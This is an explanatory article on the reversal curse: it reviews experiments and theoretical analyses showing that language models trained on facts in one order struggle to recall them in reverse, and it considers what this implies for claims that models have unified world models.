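# Does the reversal curse show that language models have no unified world model?

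## What is the reversal curse, and what does "unified world model" mean?

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to retrieve a fact when the query reverses the order in which the model was trained on it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*. In their best-known example, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, who the actor Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name Cruise.

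Both questions concern the same fact about two people, and someone who knew that fact well could usually recall it starting from either person. The failure has therefore entered a larger dispute over whether language models form a unified model of the world from their training text or only accumulate associations between stretches of words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers it a basic defect that calls for new mechanisms. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lot of earlier research took it as a sign that models memorize single facts without capturing higher-level rules. By contrast, *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) treats the curse as an artifact of how a model encodes its knowledge, which suitable training can change.

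### Training, facts and queries

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large system of numerical weights that turns an input text into a prediction. It works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Most current models learn by next-token prediction: at each position in a training text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it,

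P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and an optimization procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Researchers call models that work this way autoregressive. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind, usually on a much smaller set of texts, and most experiments on the reversal curse use it to put new facts into a finished model.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, t) of a source entity, a relation and a target entity. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes (Tom Cruise, has mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). A forward query gives the entity that came first in training and asks for the second; a reverse query gives the second and asks for the first. The labels depend on the order of the training text, not on the relation. If the model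 had been trained only on the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", the question about her son would have been the forward query.

That is one reason to treat the Cruise case with some care. Outsiders do not know exactly what GPT-4 trained on, and Berglund and colleagues only suspect that its training text named the celebrity before the parent more often than after. For a controlled test, they made up facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and chose whether the name or the description came first. They also meant each description to fit only one person. This matters because, for many real relations, a reverse query can have several right answers, as when a mother has several children.

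Published definitions of the curse differ in strictness. Berglund and colleagues say a model has it when, given a description d, the probability P(n | d) of the correct name n is no higher than that of a random name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) uses a looser definition, in which a model handles statements of the form aRb well, where R is a relation between a and b, but has difficulty with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. A model that answers forward queries correctly nearly always and reverse queries a third of the time meets the looser definition but may not meet the strict one.

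Two kinds of relation allow a fact to be turned round. A symmetric relation holds both ways under one name: if Barack married Michelle, Michelle married Barack. An inverse relation states the same fact from the other end under a different name, as "child of" does for "parent of". Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, write the two patterns as

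- symmetry: (e, r, f) ⇔ (f, r, e)
- inversion: (e, r, f) ⇔ (f, s, e)

where e and f are entities and r and s are relations. General knowledge of such a pattern, which a model could apply to entities it has never met, is a relation rule. The usual shorthand, "trained on 'A is B', the model fails on 'B is A'", hides the fact that such a rule has limits. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always give a valid reversal. "Tom Cruise is an actor" tells nobody which name ought to follow the words "An actor is", and a model that swapped the two sides of every sentence would be making mistakes of another sort.

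The order of the entities and the choice of relation word can also vary separately. Suppose that a model has trained on "A is the father of B", where B is a boy:

| Query | Given | Asked for | Relation word | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | A | B | same | forward |
| Who is the son of A? | A | B | inverse | forward |
| Who is the father of B? | B | A | same | reverse |
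| B is the son of whom? | B | A | inverse | reverse |

Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the rule that links "father" and "son", but it follows the order of the training sentence. Answering "Who is the father of B?" reverses that order but requires no rule about inverses, because the relation word is unchanged. A wrong answer to the last query in the table is hard to interpret because either difficulty could cause it. The central question of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is whether models fail because they lack the logic of the relation or because they learned the fact from left to right.

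The reversal curse affects facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights, not facts in its context, the text it is currently reading. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model such as GPT-4 can infer "B is A" if the prompt contains "A is B". In that case the prompt supplies both names. When the model has to rely on its weights, the query supplies only one name, and the model must produce the other from what it retained in training. The curse therefore cannot be a general inability to make a simple inference. It must concern how training stores facts or how the model retrieves them.

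### What people mean by a world model

The phrase "world model" has no agreed definition (Gupta and Pruthi, *Beyond World Models*, 2025; *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, 2025). One influential use comes from research on artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In *World Models* (2018), the term means a network that learns a compressed representation of an environment in space and time, which a much smaller controller uses to perform a task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds two overlapping senses in recent work: a model for understanding, which reveals the entities, relations and mechanisms in the present situation, and a model for prediction, which is valued for how well it can simulate what happens next. Stored facts about mothers and sons have more to do with understanding, since they don't require simulating what happens next.

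Some definitions of "world model" are so broad that every language model satisfies them. *From Tokens to States* (2026) starts from a standard formalism, in which a world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action. It then treats the text so far as the state, choosing the next token as the action, and appending that token to the text as the transition. The "world" is then only the text, and every autoregressive model fits the definition, including one that writes gibberish. Failing to reverse a fact therefore can't count against a model having a world model in this sense.

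A more demanding account comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They picture a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera turns the state of a living room into an image, which a network turns first into internal activations and then into motor commands. Call the room W, the camera α, and the part of the network that produces the activations f₁. The network contains a world model M, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan, if some function g can read M off the activations and the result agrees with what one gets by describing the room directly. If φ is the function that takes the real room to the floor plan, the condition is

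φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

which means that going from the room through the camera, the network and the read-out g leads to the same place as going straight from the room to the plan. Li and colleagues require both φ and g to be simple. Without that limit g could be as elaborate as one liked, and almost any network would pass. They add that a network has *learned* its world model only if no equally simple function could have read M off the raw input, since otherwise the model was in the data from the start.

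Their test applies to a network's internals, not its behavior. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a giant table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Reversal failures are primarily facts about behavior, so drawing conclusions about internals from them requires further premises.

Gupta and Pruthi use what they regard as the prevailing conception, on which a world model consists of internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. For stored facts, the most useful definition is probably the minimal one in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). It builds on *From task structures to world models* (2023), which ties a person's knowledge of the world to a structural match between mental representations and the state of the world. Millière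 and Buckner require that relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things in its environment, and that the system's success at its task depend on that match. They leave open whether the representations must also be globally coherent, meaning that they respect the constraints and equivalences of the whole domain. "Unified" refers to this stricter requirement. A globally coherent model would treat "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise" as equivalent.

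### Three claims under one name

"Language models build world models" can therefore mean at least three things, and a reversal failure bears on each of them differently.

**The structure claim** is that some, though not necessarily all, of the model's internal representations mirror structure in the world. This is roughly what Li and colleagues' criteria test for. A reversal failure would count against the claim only if it showed that none of the model's activations match the world in a way that helps the model, even when it answers correctly. A single wrong answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is far from showing that, because a network could hold an accurate map of European cities and still fail to name a son when given his mother's name.

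**The rule claim** is that the model has learned rules about relations, for instance that marriage is symmetric and that the parent-child relation has an inverse. A failure counts against this claim only if it persists when the model needs only the rule, either because the fact is already in the context or because the query keeps the training order and changes only the relation word. A model that passes in those conditions but fails on reverse queries from memory has the rule and lacks something else, possibly the ability to find the fact that the rule should apply to.

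**The shared-record claim** is that the model stores each fact in a single representation that it can retrieve from either entity. The obvious example of such a store is a traditional knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by labelled links. The alternative is directional storage, in which the model can retrieve a fact from one of its entities but not from the other. A reversal failure counts directly against the shared-record claim if the model answers the forward query, which shows that it has stored the fact, but giving it the other entity in a valid reverse query does not raise the probability of the right answer. Since the claim covers every fact, one well-established exception is enough to refute it as stated. Someone could still hold the weaker view that models store many or most facts this way, which depends on how many exceptions there are.

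A printed French–English dictionary roughly illustrates how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its entries match real correspondences between the two languages, and a reader can look up *chien* and find "dog" at once. A reader who starts from "dog" needs the English–French half, which repeats the same correspondence. With both halves the dictionary works in either direction, but it still has two entries for one fact, and correcting one doesn't change the other.

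The same possibility arises inside a network. Coda-Forno and colleagues distinguish a direction-agnostic representation of a fact from a second memory entry that the model has learned separately for the reverse query. Either would let a model name Pfeiffer's son, so correct answers in both directions are compatible with the shared-record claim but don't establish it. Telling the two arrangements apart requires looking inside the model.

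## How strong is the evidence that models fail to reverse facts?

GPT-4's training text is secret, so the Cruise example cannot show that the text contained the fact in only one order. Experiments with made-up facts provide better evidence because the researchers controlled every sentence that stated those facts.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2023. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of people who do not exist, then sorted the pairs at random into three sets of 30. In one set the name always came before the description, in another the description always came first, and in the last each fact appeared in both orders, though never in the same document. With 30 paraphrases for each order, this made 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these documents. They then tested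 each fact that had appeared in only one order, using ten questions and unfinished sentences that were not in the training data, and gave credit only for an exact match. The table shows their scores for the largest GPT-3 and for a small one trained on a larger dataset of the same kind.

| Model and training set | Order in training | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), 3,600 documents | name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
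| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), 3,600 documents | description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 (350 million parameters), 40,000 documents | name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 (350 million parameters), 40,000 documents | description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The forward scores in the name-first rows are low partly because of how answers are marked. A model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. The reverse scores are harder to explain away. A model guessing at random among 30 names would be right about 3.3% of the time.

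A model that scores zero may still have learned something about the reverse direction. The researchers scored only the model's most probable reply, so the correct name counted only if it was more probable than every alternative. Training could have made "Daphne Barrington" a thousand times more probable as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and accuracy would have stayed at zero as long as another name was more probable still. To detect such partial learning, they also gave the model each description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set.

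The test found no sign that training made the correct name more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and the two probabilities did not differ significantly in any of the twelve runs (the p-values of their t-tests range from 0.07 to 0.81). In eleven of the twelve, the correct name was on average slightly *less* probable than the random one. With only 30 names per run, the test could have missed a very small increase, but if training had left a faint reverse link, the averages should still have tended to favor the correct name. This is the result that meets the strict definition of the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues concede that no test of outputs can show directly what a model has inferred, since training rewards it for predicting what people write, not for stating all the implications.

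The researchers tried to help the models succeed. They included some facts in both orders because people often state the same fact both ways, and a model that learned this pattern might have applied it to the other facts. Thirty facts is not much to learn a pattern from, although GPT-3's original training data presumably contained many more examples. Changing the learning rate and batch size made no difference, and neither did switching to Llama-1, a model family from Meta. In the 40,000-document run, they raised the number of facts per set to 100, with 100 paraphrases each, and the reverse scores did not change. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains a short prefix to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. After prompt tuning on paraphrases of a single fact, the model was no more likely to produce the name when given the right description than when given an unrelated one.

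When the original statement was in the prompt, every size of GPT-3 reversed it correctly between 96.7% and 100% of the time, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain the failure.

Another of their experiments replaced the descriptions with instructions. Some Llama-1 models were trained on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". There were 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them the training set also included an example of the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100 pairs, accuracy was above 80% for models trained on instructions with the question first and below 7% for those trained with the answer first. The second group's few correct answers may be luck, because a plausible answer to one question sometimes fits another.

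### Models trained from scratch

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, and a trained model may treat a few thousand extra sentences differently from what it learned in its original training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models also trained on reverse questions and answers for half of these people. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked similar questions about the other half, so the models had plenty of training on the task but had not been given the answers to these particular questions.

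Allen-Zhu and Li found that models had close to zero accuracy when asked to name a person from biographical details, even in what should have been the easiest version, where the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Rewriting each biography five times with the sentences shuffled did not help, though a model trained on such varied biographies could answer more than 96.6% of forward questions about people it had not been quizzed on. The result was the same with three network designs, and with 50 times as much data and models 5.5 times as large. Accuracy rose only when the researchers moved the names later in the biographies, which meant the queries were no longer reversed.

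They concluded from this that generative language models cannot do such a search. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because their models were far smaller than GPT-4 and had learned each fact in only one order, from text in which no biography put an attribute before the name. Within those limits, the models failed almost completely, which shows that fine-tuning did not cause the failure.

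Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, studied language models of up to 52 billion parameters that had trained on ordinary text. They used influence functions, which estimate how much adding a given training text would change the probability of a given output. In the texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", the office consistently came before the name. They then tested made-up sentences, using the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that named the office first kept a high influence through all kinds of rewording, but sentences that named Pfaff first had much less. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence did not change its influence further, so the remaining influence came from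 the name alone.

The same thing happened with translation. Grosse and colleagues report that, for a query asking for an English-to-Mandarin translation, swapping the order of the two languages in the most influential texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print in full, however, it falls from 0.116 to 0.030, about a factor of four. Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020. These scores estimate how a small change would affect an already trained model, and they rest on several approximations. They are not a reversal test, but they suggest that order matters in the same way for large models and natural text, where nobody had arranged the facts to run in one direction.

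### GPT-4 and the celebrities' parents

The Cruise example comes from an experiment on real people that is much easier to criticize. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified the parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases. That figure is generous, because they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success.

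GPT-4's training text is secret, and the two percentages are also calculated over different sets of parents. The 79% covers all the parents the researchers asked for, whereas the 33% covers only those GPT-4 had already named, so its forward score (naming the parent when given the child) on that second set is 100% by construction. Most famous people's parents are obscure, so a model has less text about them to learn from. A parent may also appear in print under a maiden name, a married name or just as "his mother", and a query that uses one of these can miss what the model learned under another.

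The results also depend on the prompt. The one in this experiment included a sample exchange in which the assistant replied "I don't know" to a question about a little-known woman, which may have made GPT-4 more likely to decline to answer. In a post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Berglund, Tong and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 could sometimes name Cruise with a differently worded prompt. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous actors whose surname differs from their parent's.

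OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this by testing Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. So privacy training does not explain the whole gap. The other problems remain, and the researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

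### Newer models

The 2023 scores come from models that have since been replaced, but newer models fail in much the same way on invented facts. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on forward facts alone, it answered almost no reverse queries. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Berglund's invented celebrities. They also trained it to produce random names from the list, so that it would not fail just because it had never practiced writing them. The fine-tuned model still could not produce the name from a description, and allowing it up to 16 attempts per question did not help.

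Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning before answering would help Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse facts. They fine-tuned it on sample chains from another model and then rewarded it for correct final answers, which raised its reverse scores. One of its chains shows how. Asked to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the names it had trained on, recalling that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and Tyler Oakridge walked on Mars, and rejected them one after another.

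Each of those checks runs forwards, from name to description, so the model can find the right person without reversing a fact. But it has to generate the right name and then reproduce that person's description correctly, and Chaudhry and colleagues found both steps unreliable. Accuracy on a single attempt was low, well below the accuracy with the whole training set in context. Searching for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son this way would take longer, because there are many more candidates than the 120 names in this test.

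Having a model write out what it remembers before answering works better with well-known texts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with the US national anthem. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Llama-3-405B all failed to give the preceding line, even when told to reason step by step. But when the researchers asked first for the lines surrounding the given line, and then which of them came before it, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on every poem, speech and nursery rhyme in the collection. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar method for Bible verses, in which GPT-4 writes down the verse's number, subtracts one and recites the verse with the new number. In these cases the model retrieves the text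 in its usual order and then reads the answer off its own output.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurement for real facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions in both directions, counting the order in which the article names the two entities as forward. They put the questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, without search or other tools. To separate facts a model lacked from facts it had stored but could not retrieve, they looked at the facts it could supply when given the article's text up to the answer.

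With written reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of such facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse in reverse. Written reasoning raised GPT-5's forward score by 12 points and its reverse score by 19, which left a gap of about two points. The disadvantage vanished when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, but in that format the question contains both names. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning helps a model recall stored facts that it otherwise almost never produces, even when the question doesn't require several steps. But when the model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

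A nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap between 96.7% and 0.1%. But the two tests measure different things, so the smaller gap does not show that models learned to reverse facts between GPT-3 and GPT-5. A fact in Wikipedia usually appears on other pages too, and some of those state it in the opposite order. For many of Calderon's reverse questions, the model may therefore have already seen the fact in the order the question needed. Berglund and colleagues had warned that large, varied training sets could hide the curse for all but the rarer facts. In the comments on their LessWrong post, one of them doubted that the curse limited models much in practice, since people had not noticed it before.

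On this reading, the recent results are consistent with each other. A model trained on a fact in only one order still fails almost completely on reverse queries, but the disadvantage is modest for facts that many people write about. It is smaller than the effect of obscurity. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

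None of these studies covers models released since the spring of 2026, and there appears to be no good reversal test of models that can search the web. Such a test would reveal little about how models store facts, because a search that finds a page with both names puts the fact into the model's context, where even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse it.

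## Why is a fact stored in one direction, and is the reverse lost or only hard to reach?

A model that trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. Training therefore adjusts the weights to make the film's title more probable after "Daphne Barrington is the director of". The model is also trained to predict what follows the title, but that is a full stop or another sentence, so it never has to produce "Daphne Barrington" from the title.

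According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, training on texts where a precedes b raises P(b | a) but does not guarantee a higher P(a | b). *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) treats each stretch of text as an input and the next token as its label. A reversed sentence would pair the input "B is" with the label A. Paraphrases that keep A in front never provide that pair, which would explain why 30 paraphrases of each fact did not help GPT-3.

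Experimental evidence supports blaming the training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned one two-billion-parameter model on Berglund's invented celebrities. The model answered no reverse queries correctly when trained to predict the next token, but 88% when trained to fill in blanks.

Training adjusts a model's weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the gradient on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B, but does not affect its representation of B. This is slightly overstated, because the model also trains on predicting what comes after B, which can change its representation of B, but nothing in the sentence pushes that representation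 towards A.

This argument is incomplete because a network uses the same weights for every entity. A change that helps it get from A to B might also help it get from B to A, even though it was never trained to do that. Whether this happens depends on how the network implements the fact.

### A lookup table that works one way

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal computations of neural networks, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues that the result didn't surprise him. He thinks the model has something like a lookup table with an entry for "after 'A is', output B", and that going from B to A would take a separate entry.

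Nanda sketches how a model might look up the name of Tom Cruise's mother. Early attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, mark the token "Cruise" as coming straight after "Tom". A neuron that responds only to this combination then makes "Mary" more likely as the next token, with "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to follow. Nanda thinks the hard parts are recognizing one name out of all possible inputs and connecting it to one name out of all possible outputs. To answer the reverse query, the model must recognize "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and produce "Tom Cruise", and the existing neuron doesn't help with either.

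He could not see any reasonable way for a network to implement the symmetry. Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, suggested giving two equivalent items opposite vectors, so that multiplying either by −1 produces the other. He called this solution unreasonable himself and noted that it fails when three or more items are equivalent.

Nanda's account of the mechanism is an informed guess, because he did not measure it in GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not published. But it fits a later finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues, who saw signs of separate entries even in models that had learned to answer in both directions.

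A small example shows why the reverse entry would stay empty. Suppose a model can output only four names and trains on two facts: Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dan. For each pair of names it keeps a number Wᵢⱼ, the score of name j after reading name i, and it converts scores into probabilities with the standard formula

P(j | i) = exp(Wᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Wᵢₖ).

All the scores start at zero, so each name has a probability of 1/4. A training step on Alice's marriage changes the scores in her row by

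ΔWⱼ = η (yⱼ − P(j | Alice)),

where yⱼ is 1 for Bob and 0 for the other names, and η is the learning rate. If η is 1, Bob's score rises by 3/4 and the others fall by 1/4. The rows for Carol, Bob and Dan do not change, because the model did not use them to make the prediction. After one step on each fact, the matrix looks like this:

| Name read | Score of Alice | Score of Carol | Score of Bob | Score of Dan |
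|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Carol | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top-right block, which leads from wives to husbands, now has nonzero entries. With more training, P(Bob | Alice) would approach 1. The bottom-left block, which leads from husbands to wives, stays at zero however long training lasts, because Bob and Dan are never inputs. After reading "Bob", the model still gives Alice a probability of 1/4.

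### What two theorems prove

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that much the same happens in a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network design behind current language models. Each fact in their training data consists of three tokens, one each for an entity, a relation and another entity. Some pairs of entities appear in both orders and others in only one. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the directions the model has trained on. In a missing direction it never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess.

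The result holds even though the other pairs contain evidence that the two relations are inverses. In the simplified network, the answer depends only on the row of scores for the entity in the query, and the relation token drops out of the formula. Training on one pair doesn't change the rows for the others. The network therefore cannot represent a rule about relations, so it could not have learned one from any number of examples.

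Deeper networks don't have this restriction, so experiments on them are more informative. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. For those 60 pairs, the probability of the right answer to the reverse query, averaged over ten runs, stayed at its starting level or fell. They also plotted the network's scores for one entity given the other as input. The scores were large for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for the missing one, as in the matrix above.

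Ma and colleagues use a different kind of argument. Zhu and colleagues follow the weights as they change, whereas Ma and colleagues ask where training will eventually take them. Many different matrices can fit the same facts, and gradient descent favors some over others. Building on earlier work, they analyze the matrix W that solves

minimize ½‖W‖*² subject to score(right answer) − score(wrong answer) ≥ 1

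for every training fact and every wrong answer. Here ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when a few simple patterns account for most of the matrix.

Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a model that has trained only on forward facts. Given a reverse query about b, the solution assigns the correct a exactly the same score as every other a. The proof rests on these assumptions:

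- The network has one layer, and its attention never changes, so the entity and the relation word always count equally.
- Each entity is a single token, with a vector that does not overlap with any other entity's.
- The vector for the reverse relation is the exact negative of the vector for the forward relation.
- There are at least two facts, and the minimization problem has only one solution.

With the two couples from the example, the formulas in their proof again put zeros in the whole block from husbands to wives, but the relation word now has an effect of its own. Training on "husband" raises the scores of Bob and Dan and lowers those of Alice and Carol. "Wife" is the opposite vector, so it has the opposite effect. On the query about Bob's wife, Alice and Carol each score 1/6, and Bob and Dan each score −1/6 (up to a common factor). The model therefore favors the right kind of answer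 but does not distinguish between the two women. Similarly, GPT-3 gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

Ma and colleagues think the zero block can be avoided. They prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" to the same one-layer network's training data makes the correct reverse answer score highest, although these sentences do not state any fact in reverse. This counts against Nanda's suspicion that there is no reasonable way to implement the symmetry, at least in a network this simple. The gradient explanation therefore shows why ordinary training on one-way facts doesn't produce the reverse link, but it doesn't rule out that a network trained from left to right could form one.

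### Two strings or one fact?

Some commenters on LessWrong doubted that a model should link the two directions. One of them, Portia, noted that everyday English doesn't grammatically mark which statements hold both ways, so a reader has to work out from the meaning whether an "is" can be reversed. Language models also learn to predict text, and there is no reason for a good predictor to give "A is B" and "B is A" equal probabilities, because people write them in different contexts and with different frequencies.

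To test for the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues checked whether training on one order of a fact raised the probability of the other order at all, not whether it made the two equally probable. They used descriptions that each fitted only one person. They argue that even a pure predictor of text should have learned to raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", because a text that contains one is more likely than other texts to contain the other. They call the failure to do this a failure of meta-learning, or learning how to learn from new text.

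In the comments, one of the researchers extended the argument to relations that cannot be reversed. After "A mothered B", sentences such as "B knows A" and "B likes A" also become more likely, so a model would benefit from forming some association from B to A whatever the relation. A statement and its reverse are different strings, which explains why the model need not treat them alike, but not why training on the first doesn't make the second any more likely.

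### Recovering A by trying every candidate

Although a model may be unable to produce A from B, someone with access to its probabilities can still find A. Take a list of candidate names, put each into the forward sentence, and see which makes B most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) ∝ P(B | A) P(A),

so if all the names are equally likely beforehand, the one that gives B the highest probability is the best answer. For the two couples, this means reading down Bob's column in the matrix instead of along his row. The column has 3/4 in Alice's row and −1/4 in Carol's, so Bob's wife is Alice. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, where training pushes the forward probability close to 1, the search would find the right partner even though the reverse query does no better than chance.

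The pairing must therefore be in the weights. The researchers matched the invented celebrities' names and descriptions at random, so the model has no other source for it. This means the model learned the fact and has not lost it.

Still, a fact that can be recovered only by search is stored only in a weak sense. The commenter GoteNoSente gave a comparison from mathematics. In certain number systems, raising a number to a power is easy, but working backwards to the exponent is so hard that cryptographers base codes on the difficulty. Given enough time, someone with a program that computes powers could find any exponent by trying them all, but it would be odd to say that the program stores the exponents.

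Learned facts are arbitrary, so a record of each pairing has to exist somewhere. But searching for the reverse of a fact requires a list of candidates from elsewhere, a separate run of the model for each candidate, and a further step to compare the results.

"Hard to reach" could also mean that the model has a weak link from B to A, which a better prompt might strengthen. There is little support for this, since Berglund and colleagues found no increase in the probability of the right name for facts that appeared in only one order. A comment by jefftk on their post describes the problem better, saying that the information about a celebrity's parent is "indexed" under the celebrity. Someone who has only the parent's name would have to go through the entries.

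### Choosing from four names

Models do much better when a multiple-choice question gives them a short list of candidates. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund's celebrities, some introduced name first and others description first. They then asked for names and descriptions, both in open questions and in questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. They scored open answers by the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's reply, so a few common words can be enough to produce a low score. The ranges below cover the six models, each averaged over three training runs.

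| Order in training | Given | Asked for | Direction | Open questions | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| name first | name | description | forward | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7% |
| name first | description | name | reverse | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3% |
| description first | description | name | forward | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4% |
| description first | name | description | reverse | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2% |

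After training on text that gave the name before the description, the models almost never produced the right name from a description, but they chose it from four options about as often as they chose the right description for a name. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can understand that a name and a description refer to the same person. They see the curse as mainly a problem of backward recall.

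After description-first training, the models could answer open questions such as "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" nearly every time, but they did little better than guessing when asked to pick the correct name from four options.

Lin and colleagues propose that models start from names when they recall biographical facts. To test this, they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Between 70% and 100% of the facts they wrote about the invented celebrities had a name as the subject, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, a model trained on text that put the description before the name wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and picked him, although the composer was Uriah Hawthorne. A measure of information flow in two Llama-2 models also showed that names influenced the choice more than descriptions did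 in the middle and later layers.

If that is right, it explains the odd pattern. A model that learned "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" can recall a description from each of the four names and pick the name whose description matches the question. If it learned the fact with the description first, it can't recall the description from the name, because the name came second.

Lin and colleagues consider the objection that a model might simply pick the name that appeared alongside the description in training. They reply that this cannot fully explain the results, since the two appeared together just as often in the description-first documents. That answers the objection if the association ignores order, but the models could also have chosen the right name through forward retrieval alone. This would be a small-scale version of the candidate search, so their success with four options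 does not show a link from description to name.

The tendency to start from names was also hard to train away. Extending training from 3 to 20 passes through the description-first documents left the models near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions and answers about a second group of invented people improved results for that group but not for the original one. Lin and colleagues did not establish where the tendency comes from or whether the leading commercial models have it.

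Calderon and colleagues argue from results on much stronger models that the reverse is only hard to reach. In one of their examples, a model can recall that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple choice, so they classify the reversal curse as a failure of recall rather than missing knowledge.

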